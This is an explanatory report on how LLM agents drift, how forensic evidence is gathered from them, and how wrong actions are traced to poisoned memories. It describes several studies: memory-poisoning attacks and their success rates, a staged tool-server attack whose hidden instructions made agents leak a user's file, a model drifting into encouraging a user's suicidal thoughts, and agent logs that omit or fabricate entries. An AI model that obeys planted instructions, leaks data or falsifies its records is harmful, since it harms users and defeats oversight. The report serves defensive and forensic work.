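Some researchers look for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while it produces text. A persona vector is a direction in these activations that corresponds to a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to calculate one. Researchers collect activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other:

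v = (average with the trait) − (average without it).

To monitor a later reply with activations a, they can calculate its projection

a · v / ‖v‖,

which is larger the further the reply lies in the direction of the trait.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a model's whole character. They had three open models play up to 275 roles, such as an engineer, a jester and a ghost, and compared the activations with those of the model's normal assistant character. The difference defines an axis that measures how far a model is from that character. The models stayed in character during coding and other bounded tasks, but drifted in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within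 their normal range along the axis reduced such replies without making the models less capable.

Matching invoices is a bounded task, so this kind of drift probably didn't cause the June alarm. It would be more plausible in an agent that answers upset suppliers all day. In either case, the manufacturer couldn't measure the drift directly, because it rents its model and cannot see the activations.

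### Accumulated memory

An agent's notes can become wrong without an attacker. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising loses detail and gradually makes stored memory less accurate. For instance, "Supplier 212 often delivers in two parts, so check both records" might become "Supplier 212 delivers in parts", and later "Part deliveries from supplier 212 are normal". The last version could lead the invoice agent to pay for goods that never arrived.

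Even accurate memories can affect unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, wrote 105 scenarios in which an agent calls a tool for a professional task. They ran each with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories of a personal preference irrelevant to the task. In one scenario, an agent with a memory that the user skims novels chose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

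They measured the share of the task's critical settings that were worse than in the run without memories. Across eight models, this share was 38% to 83% with the preference memories and 5% to 12% with the neutral ones. These are worst cases, because a language model revised each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that the memories no longer shared words with the task, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. A system prompt telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings only from 50% to 33%. If the invoice agent's notes are the cause, the manufacturer should therefore remove them rather than just tell the agent to ignore them.

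*DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored information about a user also changes the reasoning that models give when they offer advice. The effects were medium to large (about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations). However, the tests used single questions, not working agents. Dabas and colleagues likewise say that nobody knows how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The manufacturer therefore cannot estimate the rate from this research and has to test its own agent.

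Turning off all of an agent's memories at once shows only that at least one of them affects its behaviour. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead replays an episode with one memory neutralised at a time, which can help to find the harmful one.

### Restoring the instructions but not the notes

Tallam tested a combination similar to the edited instructions and notes in the table. A GPT-4.1 mini agent started with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. He then changed them to favour quick, decisive answers, and let the agent save memories from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. Finally, he restored the original instructions but kept the memories. The five test tasks included a suspicious payment and a supplier contract. A second model scored how strongly each answer showed the decisive style.

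The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after he restored the instructions. The share of the change that remained was therefore

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Anyone who compared only the instruction files would have concluded that the agent was back to normal. The test covered only five tasks and one model family, so it is a demonstration rather than a reliable estimate.

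In a larger pilot, Tallam generated 240 answers with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and measured how far they were from the original agent's answers, without using a model as a judge. This time the memories were 50 general technical questions with short answers, unrelated to the tasks. After he restored the instructions, the distance in meaning was still about 80% of what it had been with both the instructions and the memories changed. But Tallam says he could not rule out that the unrelated memories changed the answers simply by adding text to the prompt.

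The same doubt applies to run 3, because turning the notes off also makes the prompt much shorter. The manufacturer should repeat that run with the notes from March, or with harmless notes of the same length, as Dabas and colleagues did with their neutral memories. If the rate falls only when the notes are off, the cause may be their length rather than their content.

### What to do while the cause is unknown

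The agent handles about two mismatched invoices a day. If it pays 40% of them, it makes about four wrong payments a week, each of up to €10,000, compared with one every five weeks at the old rate. The manufacturer can respond in five ways, from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the manufacturer does | Cost if the alarm is false | What to preserve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Logs more detail and has clerks check a sample of payments | An hour or two of checking a day | Logs that the system would soon delete |
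| Narrow permissions | Lowers the limit from €10,000 to €1,000 | Clerks handle all larger invoices | The old permissions and the time of the change |
| Require approval | Has a clerk confirm every payment | More than eight hours a day, at ten minutes for each of fifty invoices | The agent's own decisions, before a clerk corrects them |
| Suspend credentials | Asks the bank to refuse the agent's requests | Fifty invoices a day wait, which may mean late fees and lost discounts | The running session and a list of unfinished payments |
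| Restore an earlier state | Brings back the March instructions, notes and model | The agent loses what it has learned since, including genuine changes of bank account | A complete copy of the present agent, including its notes |

Preserving evidence properly takes more care than the last column suggests, but a hasty copy is better than none. Restoring the old notes before copying the current ones would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

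Wang and colleagues warn that stopping an agent abruptly can do damage. A trading agent might have bought shares but not yet made the trade that protects against a loss. The invoice agent might have sent a payment but not recorded it, so its replacement would pay again. At one of their four levels of containment, the agent may finish its current task but not plan a new one until a person has reviewed it. At the most severe level, the agent moves to an isolated environment where its tools return realistic but harmless replies. The manufacturer also has to restrict any sub-agents.

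For the June alarm, the manufacturer should lower the limit immediately and run the tests that day. If the tests confirm that the agent is paying mismatched invoices, a clerk should approve every payment until someone has fixed the cause. Suspending the agent would be excessive unless there are signs of an attack.

The lasting remedy depends on the cause. After a model update, the manufacturer can go back to the old version while the provider still offers it. If long sessions are the cause, the manufacturer can start a new one every fifty invoices. Rath proposes adding examples from the baseline period to the prompt, which reduced drift by 70% in his simulation. Regularly summarising the agent's history reduced drift by 52%, but *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* identifies repeated summarising as a cause of drift. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the fixed tests after either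 remedy.

### When a change is an improvement

Useful agents are supposed to adapt, so a change in behaviour may be an improvement. The invoice agent, for example, may have learned that one supplier always rounds its quantities to full boxes, and stopped referring these differences to clerks. It would then send clerks fewer invoices because it had become better at its job. If the manufacturer reset the agent after every alarm, it would pay for an agent with memory but never benefit from that memory.

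Deciding whether such a change is good takes human judgement as well as statistics. The manufacturer can collect the invoices that the agent pays now but would have sent to a clerk in March, and ask a clerk to judge them without seeing the agent's decision. If the clerk would have paid nearly all of them, the head of accounts payable can approve the change and add it to the written rules, so that the agent no longer depends on a note that might change again.

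Small changes that an agent makes to itself can add up, just as approved updates can. Tallam considers the resulting unauthorised behaviour the main danger in agents that modify themselves. For example, accepting rounded quantities from one supplier is harmless, but an agent that starts accepting them from every supplier, and then accepts larger differences, could end up routinely paying for missing goods.

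Stable behaviour can still be wrong, because the baseline may contain mistakes. Menon and colleagues also point out that an agent that resists drift may be harder to correct. The models that kept pursuing profit after the researchers changed the goal were stable, but they were no longer following their instructions.

An agent may also behave well in tests but differently at work. Several models tested by Menon and colleagues kept to their goal throughout the standard test but drifted as soon as they inherited a bad transcript. The invoice agent could likewise pass all 50 fixed tests in a fresh session but still make mistakes in the ninth hour of a month-end run. Clerks should therefore keep checking a random sample of real payments, including some from the end of long sessions, even when no alarm has sounded.

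## Collecting and preserving the evidence an agent leaves

Suppose a clerk checking a sample of June's payments finds that €8,400 meant for supplier 212 went to an account the supplier has never used. To find out how the wrong account number got into the payment, the manufacturer needs the agent's notes, instructions and tool calls from the day of the payment. Some of this evidence disappears within minutes, and some exists only if somebody arranged beforehand to record it.

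### Two meanings of "memory forensics"

In digital forensics, the examination of computers for evidence, "memory" usually means working memory (RAM), which holds the data of running programs until the power goes off. Investigators copy RAM to find data that programs never wrote to disk, such as a message to a tool.

An agent's memory is what it stores and later reads back into its context. The invoice agent's supplier notes are in a database and survive a restart. An investigator reads the notes and tries to establish when each one appeared and which document it came from.

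Investigating the wrong payment requires both kinds of examination. The notes may contain the false account number, and the server's working memory may still hold the request that the agent sent to the bank. The manufacturer cannot copy the model's working memory because the model runs on the provider's computers. A company that runs a model on its own machines can examine more. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) documents prompt histories, model files and settings that three popular programs for running local models leave behind.

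### What to collect first

The manufacturer should start with whatever will disappear soonest.

| Order | Evidence | What destroys it | How to save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working memory of the agent's server | New data within minutes, or the end of the process | Pause the virtual machine and save a snapshot |
| 2 | The current session, unfinished payments and records of sub-agents | The end of the session, or automatic clean-up | Copy them from the snapshot |
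| 3 | Runtime logs | Clean-up at the next start | Copy them before anyone restarts the agent |
| 4 | Supplier notes and instructions | The agent's next edit, or a well-meant correction by staff | Copy the database and files with their timestamps |
| 5 | Transcripts, old configurations and schedules | Routine deletion after weeks or months | Copy the whole disk |
| 6 | Records at the bank, the model's provider and the login server | Each organisation's own deletion rules | Ask on the first day that they keep them |

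The manufacturer can stop further losses without touching the server by asking the bank to refuse the agent's requests. It can then take the snapshot before stopping the program. A capture program that runs on the server may alter files on the disk. Devine (2026) set out to measure this effect in *Assessing the Impact of Memory Acquisition on Key Windows Artifacts*. Taking the snapshot from outside the virtual machine avoids this problem. The manufacturer has to guard the snapshot carefully because it may contain private keys.

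For each copy, the investigator should write down who made it and when, record its hash, and then work on a second copy.

### How Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw

Investigators also have to know which files an agent writes. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked this out for OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant described earlier. They installed it on a virtual machine with Debian Linux and read its source code to learn where it might store data. They then repeated four steps:

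1. Save a complete copy of the disk, called an image.
2. Carry out one action, such as sending the agent a message or having it start a sub-agent.
3. Save a second image, and let a program list every file that appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps.
4. Filter out the operating system's background activity, open the remaining files and compare them with the known input.

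If a file changes right after the researchers send OpenClaw a message, and the file contains the message's text, OpenClaw records messages in that file. The manufacturer could find where the invoice agent keeps its records the same way, by sending it a test invoice before anything goes wrong.

The same request did not always leave the same traces. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of periodic duties, so an empty list of scheduled tasks does not prove that nobody asked for a reminder. The configuration files and folder layout stayed the same from run to run, while the agent's reasoning, notes and choice of tools varied.

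They sort the evidence into five classes.

| Class | Question it helps to answer | Example in OpenClaw | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How did the agent reach its decision? | Reasoning text in the transcripts | The stated grounds for paying |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent, and what could it do? | Settings, personality files, login data | Matching rules, €10,000 limit, tool list |
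| Knowledge and recall | What did it know? | Daily notes and a search index | Supplier notes |
| Communication | Who told it what? | Messages and uploaded files | Invoices and emails |
| Actions and effects | What did it do? | Tool calls and their results | Lookups and payments |

Gruber and Hilgert compared these classes with published lists of traces from Microsoft's AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app. All the AI-specific traces fitted the classes, but nobody has yet tested the scheme by examining other agents directly.

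### Transcripts, notes, backups and schedules

Session transcripts are the richest source of evidence in OpenClaw. Each line is a separate record that refers to the one before it. When the agent calls a tool, one record gives the tool's name and inputs, and a later record with the same call number gives the result. If the invoice agent ran on OpenClaw, its transcript would show the account number it sent to the bank and the bank's reply. Other records show when someone switched the model during a session.

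A transcript contains more than the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final text to the user and hides reasoning and tool calls. An investigator who wants to know whether a clerk using the agent could have noticed a problem has to work out which parts of the transcript the clerk saw. Transcripts of sub-agents can also mislead, because they label the opening instruction as a user's message although the parent agent wrote it.

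The memory files are plain text. OpenClaw adds notes to a dated file, and its instructions tell it to read the two latest files when a session starts. A separate file of selected memories goes into every system prompt. Suppose the agent saved the false account on 3 June and made the wrong payment on 24 June. If it had written newer daily files in between, the note would have reached the model only if it was among the selected memories or the agent searched for it.

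OpenClaw also keeps backups of its main settings file, each with the time of the last change. An investigator can approximate the settings at 10:06 on 24 June by taking the latest version from before that time. Comparing successive backups can reveal a new communication channel or a change in permissions.

One file defines the scheduled tasks, and others list the time and outcome of each run. If a payment coincides with a scheduled run and no user message precedes it, the agent probably acted on the schedule. The investigator then has to find out who created that schedule, since an intruder could have.

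### What OpenClaw deletes, hides or never stores

OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, but only when it starts or when someone changes the log settings. An agent that has run for a month may therefore still have a month of logs, and an administrator who restarts it to fix a problem will delete all but the last day. Those logs may be the only record of which tools the agent had available. They also list tool calls independently of the transcript, so if a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript.

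Deleting a conversation in OpenClaw removes it from the index and adds ".deleted" and the time to the file's name, but leaves the contents on disk.

The largest gap in the evidence is the exact context, the complete text that OpenClaw sends to the model with each request. OpenClaw assembles it from instructions, notes, tool descriptions and earlier messages, but does not save it. The session index may list which files the context included, but this list can be missing or cover only the latest request. An investigator can partly reconstruct an old note from the agent's edits in the transcript, unless a person changed the file directly. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces earlier messages with a summary and marks the place in the transcript.

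Reasoning records may not show why an agent acted. OpenClaw stores whatever reasoning the model's provider returns, which for current Claude and Gemini models is a summary, sometimes with encrypted data. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which models' stated reasoning often omitted the cues that had shaped their answers. If a summary includes the claim that the account "matches the supplier notes", the investigator should check the notes and not treat the sentence as proof of why the agent paid.

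The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and leaves out working memory and network traffic. Gruber and Hilgert also published a program, `artifact-examiner`, that merges OpenClaw's logs, transcripts and settings into a timeline and looks for mismatches. They say it saved them work in their own analyses. They report no measured error rate, so an investigator should check its findings against the original files.

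### Recovering tool calls from working memory

If the logs are gone, some tool calls may still be in working memory. *With or Without Logs* (Satter, Salmon and colleagues, 2026), presented at the forensics conference DFRWS USA, describes MCPRecon, a method for recovering the messages that agents and their tools exchange through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These messages have a standard format and were readable as plain text in the memory of the programs the researchers examined.

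MCPRecon first finds the processes that might have handled such messages. It searches their memory for fixed markers, such as the word "jsonrpc", and extracts the surrounding text. It discards any text that does not follow the message format, then pairs each request with the reply that has the same number. The protocol does not require timestamps, so the order of events is partly guesswork.

The researchers tested two coding assistants, Codex and GitHub Copilot, with three tool servers each, on a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. For each combination, they prompted the assistant once to list the available tools and twice to call a tool, then copied the memory. In a harder test, they ran all 18 prompts on one machine before copying its memory once.

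| Messages recovered | A copy after each set of three prompts | One copy after all 18 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of tools | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Tool calls | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Later activity had probably overwritten the missing messages. Satter and colleagues warn that a missing trace is not evidence that a call never happened. The tests were small and don't show how much would remain after an hour of normal work. If an invoice agent has made thousands of calls since the wrong payment, few traces of that payment may remain.

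They also staged an attack in which a weather server answered three requests normally and added hidden instructions to its fourth reply. With two of the four models they tried, the agent then read a file in the user's workspace and sent its contents to the server, disguised as the name of a country. MCPRecon recovered the request containing the stolen data, but neither it nor a manual search found the reply containing the instructions. An investigator would have known what left the machine and through which tool, but would not have had the instructions that caused the leak.

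An earlier study, *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (2024), found much less. Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues ran two cooperating agents on a Windows 10 virtual machine and gave them three tasks, two about C++ programming and one about writing an insurance advertisement. They stopped each run after the agents had exchanged three messages, then copied the disk, working memory and network traffic.

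The disk showed that someone had installed AutoGen and when, and the script contained the user's first instruction. The network traffic showed connections to OpenAI but was encrypted, and Walker and colleagues did not try to decrypt it. The model's replies were in working memory after some tasks but not others, and the paper gives no recovery rate. The researchers could not reliably tell whether a person or an agent had written a given prompt. A log would have recorded this with almost no overhead, but AutoGen's developers had withdrawn its logging function.

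### A hash chain with three entries

Even a complete log is poor evidence if an intruder, or the manufacturer's own staff, could have rewritten it. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by linking its entries with hashes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, each entry contains its number, the hash of the entry before it and a hash of its own:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ).

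The invoice agent's log might contain these entries. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| n | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 June, 09:12: saved note "Supplier 212 has a new account, ending in 88" | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 24 June, 10:05: read the note on supplier 212 | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 24 June, 10:06: requested payment of €8,400 to the account ending in 88 | 7c09 | e3b2 |

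Someone who wants to hide the false note changes "88" to "31" in entry 1. The entry's hash is now 5d70, which doesn't match the stored hash, a41f. If they replace the stored hash too, entry 2 still refers to a41f. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every later hash, which changes the final one from e3b2 to, say, 19c4. The new chain is consistent, so only someone who kept the old final hash can prove that the entry was changed.

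He cuts off the end of the chain by deleting entry 3. The first two entries still form a valid chain, ending in 7c09, so again nobody notices unless someone elsewhere has a copy of e3b2.

Suppose the agent's program had recorded on 3 June that a clerk confirmed the new account by telephone, although nobody called. The chain would protect this false entry from later changes just as it protects true ones.

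The manufacturer therefore has to send the latest hash to somebody outside its control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept in the operator's own systems still requires others to trust the operator, and lists timestamping services, public logs and blockchains as outside options. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) explains, for robots controlled by language models, that an intruder can remove more entries unnoticed when hashes are sent less often. If the manufacturer sent one hash a day, the intruder could erase a full day of fifty payments, worth almost €500,000. The simplest solution may be to log each payment request before sending it and include the latest hash in the request. The bank would then have a copy of the hash after every payment.

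These methods predate their use with AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps. In a later scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, an intruder who takes over a machine cannot secretly change the log entries written before the break-in. In such schemes, the machine derives a new secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so the intruder finds only the key for future entries.

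### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash-linked logs with a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Hearsay* (2026) treats the program that runs the agent as an adversary that may omit, invent or alter parts of its own record. A separate process logs every request to the model and every reply, and software compares this log with the program's record. Entries that appear only in the separate log were omitted from the program's record, and entries that appear only in the program's record were invented or altered.

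*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a hash chain over the agent program's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program flagged all 28. The test was small and used planted faults, but the chain's failure follows from how it works, since the program calculated the hashes after falsifying the entries. The two logs also have to be compared automatically, because readers who received the outside log did no better at answering questions about the run.

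Zhao recommends fixing in advance which records would settle a claim and who writes them. One example is the claim "A clerk approved every payment to a new account in June". A single such payment with no approval in a complete approval log refutes it. To support it, the manufacturer needs a complete record of June's payments from a source the agent could not influence, such as the bank, and an approval for each payment to a new account. If a disk failure destroyed an hour of approvals, the answer for that hour is "undecidable". The gap should not count as a violation, because the clerk may well have approved those payments.

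If the bank lists four payments for a day and the agent's log lists three, all with valid hashes, there are several possible explanations. The agent may have made a payment without logging it, someone may have removed the entry before the hash was sent off-site, or another program may have used the agent's key. The certificate's serial number could help narrow down the cause if each instance has its own certificate.

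*AgentTrace*, an open-source tool, is designed to automate such comparisons. It combines seven kinds of logs into a timeline, checks hash chains and uses fixed rules to look for six attack patterns. Its developers advertise its reports as fit for regulators and courts, but version 0.1.0 has been tested only on synthetic data. Those tests show that the software runs, but they don't measure how often it would be wrong about a real incident.

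### A minimum recording plan for the invoice agent

| What to record | Who writes it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Every request to the model in full, the reply, the model's name and the settings | A proxy between the agent and the provider | 6 months |
| Every tool call with its inputs, result and time | A proxy between the agent and its tools | 6 months |
| Every change to a supplier note, with the old and new text and the source document | The database that holds the notes | 6 months after the note's removal |
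| Every version of the instructions, tools and limits, and who approved it | The version-control system | As long as the payments made under it |
| Every approval by a clerk, with the exact payee, account and amount | The payment gateway | As long as the payment record |
| Every payment received | The bank | The bank's own period |
| The latest hash of the log | The bank or a timestamping service | As long as the log |

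The record in the first row preserves exactly what the model received, which OpenClaw does not, but it cannot recover reasoning that the provider withholds. All the records should include the instance's identifier and a shared number for each invoice, so that an investigator can connect them. An IETF draft on auditing agents similarly has each participant keep its own records and pass shared reference data along with the task. The proxies should remove passwords and tokens before writing to the log, so that nobody can steal them from it.

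Every night, a program should compare the agent's payment records with the bank's list, checking that each payment in one appears in the other. Without this check, the independent records may sit unused until a supplier complains.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each invoice takes five model requests of about 80 kilobytes each, fifty invoices a day produce 20 megabytes, or about 5 gigabytes in a working year. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that logs every model call, tool call and safety decision, and that wrote 24,035 entries in 19 days. The system was one agent with one operator, so it is weak evidence about larger deployments. It also writes its own log, so an outside record would still be needed to expose an omission.

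### Privacy and the duty to delete

Full model requests are the most useful records in the plan and the most intrusive. They contain the names of suppliers' staff, the bank details of sole traders and whatever else people put in their emails. The approval records show how fast each clerk works. In the European Union, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, but the company can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim.

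Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. To allow deletion, *aiAuthZ* includes only a hash of the sensitive content in the chain and stores the content separately, encrypted. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain remains valid, and the manufacturer can still prove that the agent made a payment at 10:06, but not what the note said.

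A hash of predictable data can reveal that data. Anyone with a list of suppliers' account numbers can hash each one and look for a match. The manufacturer should therefore add a long random number to the content before hashing, and erase that number along with the content. It also has to find every other copy, including backups and the transcripts that OpenClaw renames rather than deletes.

The manufacturer can also store less by keeping each version of a note, invoice or instruction file once and recording which versions went into each request. It can save a hash of each complete request to check that a later reconstruction is correct. Each person's data would then be in fewer places, but if the manufacturer erased a note, it could not rebuild any request that used it.

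Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, starting in December 2027 for many uses. An agent that matches invoices probably isn't high-risk, and Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The law therefore gives the manufacturer little help in choosing what to keep.

Keeping the full text for six months is a judgement call. Thirty days would be too short, because the false note in the example caused a loss after three weeks and the June investigation needed records from March. Keeping everything for years would expose thousands of harmless emails to any intruder, just to help with a rare investigation. During the six months, the manufacturer should encrypt the full text, require two people to open it and log each access. Once it suspects an incident, it should suspend deletion of the records concerned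 and let the rest be deleted on schedule.

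## Tracing an action to a memory, and the limits of doing so

The log of the €8,400 payment shows that the invoice agent saved a note about supplier 212's new account on 3 June, read it on 24 June and requested the payment a minute later. This sequence suggests that the note may have led to the payment. But the invoice that arrived on 24 June may have contained the same account number, so the agent might have requested the payment even without the note.

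### From a stored note to a payment

A planted entry has to pass through four steps before it does harm, as Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, describe. In the invoice agent they look like this:

1. *Write.* The agent reads a document and saves something from it.
2. *Storage.* The note joins the genuine ones, often without any record of where it came from. A program may later summarise it or merge it with others.
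3. *Retrieval.* Days or weeks later, a program searches the notes for those that seem relevant to the current invoice and adds them to the model's context.
4. *Use.* The model reads the note with everything else in its context and acts on it, or doesn't.

Language models are poor at resisting this. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory (2026)* explains that a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably identify the source of each part. A line from a stranger's invoice can therefore influence the model as much as one from the head of accounts payable.

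A program can retrieve a memory without the agent acting on it. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) gave GPT-4.1 agents a planted memory that told them to send email to an outside address. The program retrieved this memory in every run. The agents obeyed it in all 60 runs about meeting follow-ups, 18 of 60 about expense budgets and none of 60 about compliance reports. A log entry showing that a memory was retrieved is therefore weak evidence that it caused what the agent did.

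### How often planted memories work

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack that reaches memory through ordinary conversation succeeded in 70% of question-answering tasks and 83% of online shopping tasks with GPT-4o. Ahad and colleagues added one document to the shared memory of three report-writing agents. Depending on the model, this raised the share of outputs containing a forbidden customer or patient identifier by 51 to 69 percentage points. Two of the four safety filters they tried, including one trained to detect memory poisoning, never raised an alarm.

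These rates come from attacks that researchers designed to succeed, mostly on older models, so they don't show how often an ordinary company's agent suffers a loss. But real attempts do occur. Ahad and colleagues cite Microsoft's Defender team, which found 31 companies in 14 industries trying to poison the memory of AI assistants over 60 days.

### Recording where each note came from

The most direct way to trace a note is to record its provenance when the agent saves it. *From Agent Traces to Trust (2026)*, a survey, recommends storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, any transformation of the text, a confidence level and later updates. The manufacturer could use such records as follows:

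1. When the agent saves a note, the database records the source document and labels the note "external" if the document came from outside the company. The model has no say in the label.
2. When a program summarises several notes, the summary inherits the "external" label if any of them had it.
3. After a wrong payment, the investigator looks up which notes were in the model's context and follows each one back to its source document.
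4. The investigator then searches for everything else that the agent saved from the same document.

The label has to be stored with the note. Ahad and colleagues tested a system that kept labels only during a session. It lost the labels in 101 of 110 attacks, and all 101 succeeded. When they stored the labels in the database and removed suspicious instructions from external documents, they blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. *MemLineage (2026)* also attaches the label to the entry itself, so that it survives when a model rewrites the text. According to the paper, an attacker who can write to the database can change the labels too, unless cryptography protects them.

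Summaries are the weak point in the scheme by Ahad and colleagues, because a summary can include a false statement from an external document and still count as internal. A label also shows only where a note came from, not whether it is true. It cannot distinguish a false change of bank account from a genuine one, since both reach the manufacturer in documents from outside.

### Telltale sequences of tool calls

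Some researchers look for attacks in the order of an agent's tool calls. Leong's study, which first appeared in June 2026 as *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*, works like this:

1. Take the log of a session and sort the tool calls by time.
2. Calculate 19 measures from the names and order of the calls, such as how often the agent read its memory and whether it did so before sending an email. The method ignores the contents of notes and emails.
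3. Give these measures to a classifier, which has learned from labelled sessions and returns a score.

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen successful attack had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The AUC fell to 0.907 when Leong kept related runs from appearing in both the training and test data. Checking only whether a memory read came before an email gave an AUC of 0.956.

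This accuracy depends on conditions that ordinary deployments rarely meet. All 2,520 sessions contained a planted memory, so the classifier learned to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones and never had to recognise a normal session. The agent also had to read its memory through a logged tool call, and the attacker's address had to be available only in that memory. The telltale sequence appeared in all 80 successful attacks in which the agent called a memory tool, but in none of the 141 in which the surrounding program inserted the memory into the context automatically. Leong adds that the sessions contained so few distinct patterns that a 22-entry lookup table did as well as the classifier.

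The method raised too many false alarms on harmless work. Across 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models, it flagged 24.7% of those where reading memory was optional and 57.6% of those where it was mandatory. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be correct. Checking for outside recipients did not solve the problem. That check alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to clients and other outsiders, and the two checks combined still flagged 58 of them. Leong has since withdrawn the claim that the method is fit for deployment.

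The invoice agent reads its notes before nearly every payment, so this detector would flag nearly all of its work. The sequence is more useful for ruling out a note as the cause. If the log covers every way a note can reach the model, and the note on supplier 212 did not reach the model before the payment, then that note did not cause the payment. The complete model requests in the manufacturer's recording plan would show which notes reached the model, including any that the program inserted without a tool call.

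### Why a transcript can point to the wrong cause

An investigator might look for the cause of a failure by reading the transcript or having a language model read it. Ahad and colleagues tested three published methods of this kind on 64 failures, all caused by planted documents. None of them was reliable. One blamed the model in all 64 cases, another blamed the model in 32 and the memory in 32, and the third called every case ambiguous. The paper's abstract mentions only the first result, which makes the methods look more uniformly wrong than they were.

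The transcripts contained a harmful output, no security alarm, and a document that read like ordinary company policy, so a faulty model seemed the natural explanation. Ahad and colleagues also argue formally that an auditor who examines only the model and its session logs cannot distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. That argument doesn't apply to an auditor who also has the stored notes and their history. A manufacturer that blames the model may replace it but keep the note, and the new model would then pay the same false account.

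Finding the decisive step within a transcript is also hard. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that language models judging transcripts identify the right step only about 14% of the time on a standard benchmark. The agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that no label based on a finished transcript can distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it, and that doing so requires an experiment.

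### Running the episode again without a memory

In a counterfactual replay, the investigator repeats an episode with one element removed or changed. For the wrong payment, the procedure would be:

1. Restore the notes, instructions, tool replies and model version of 24 June, and replace the payment interface with a simulated one.
2. Run the agent several times without changing anything, to check that it makes the wrong payment again.
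3. Remove one suspect note and run the agent the same number of times.
4. Compare how often it makes the wrong payment, put the note back and test the next suspect.

MemAudit automates this. It calculates the influence of each retrieved memory *m* as

influence(m) = harm with all memories − harm without m.

It also checks how strongly each memory contradicts others on similar subjects. It then puts influence and inconsistency on the same scale and adds 0.6 times the influence to 0.4 times the inconsistency to get the final score. The auditor deletes the memories with the highest scores.

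Tan and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of deleting the same number of memories. Planted entries made up 20% of the memory for question answering and 15% for shopping. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o.

| What the auditor deletes | Question answering | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 83.3% |
| Random memories | 74% | 87.3% |
| The most frequently retrieved | 67% | 69.2% |
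| Those that most contradict their neighbours | 58% | 78.3% |
| Those with the highest influence on replay | 32% | 48.3% |
| Those with the highest inconsistency score | 46% | 47.2% |
| Those with the highest combined score | 0% | 0% |

The combined score did much better than either part alone, but the result is sensitive to the weights. With a weight of 0.4 on influence, 34% of the question-answering attacks still succeeded, and with 0.8, 29% did. Tan and colleagues chose 0.6, which was the best of the weights they tried on these same tests, so it may work less well on another company's notes. For DeepSeek, they report both 10% and 0% on what appears to be the same question-answering test. They measured success only on attacked tasks, so it is unclear how much the deletions harmed the agent's other work.

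The method worked poorly when planted entries were more common. After the clean-up, 60% of the question-answering attacks still succeeded when planted entries made up 25% of the memory, and 86.7% of the shopping attacks succeeded when they made up 24%. At these levels, the planted entries supported one another, so removing one made little difference, and they no longer contradicted the entries around them.

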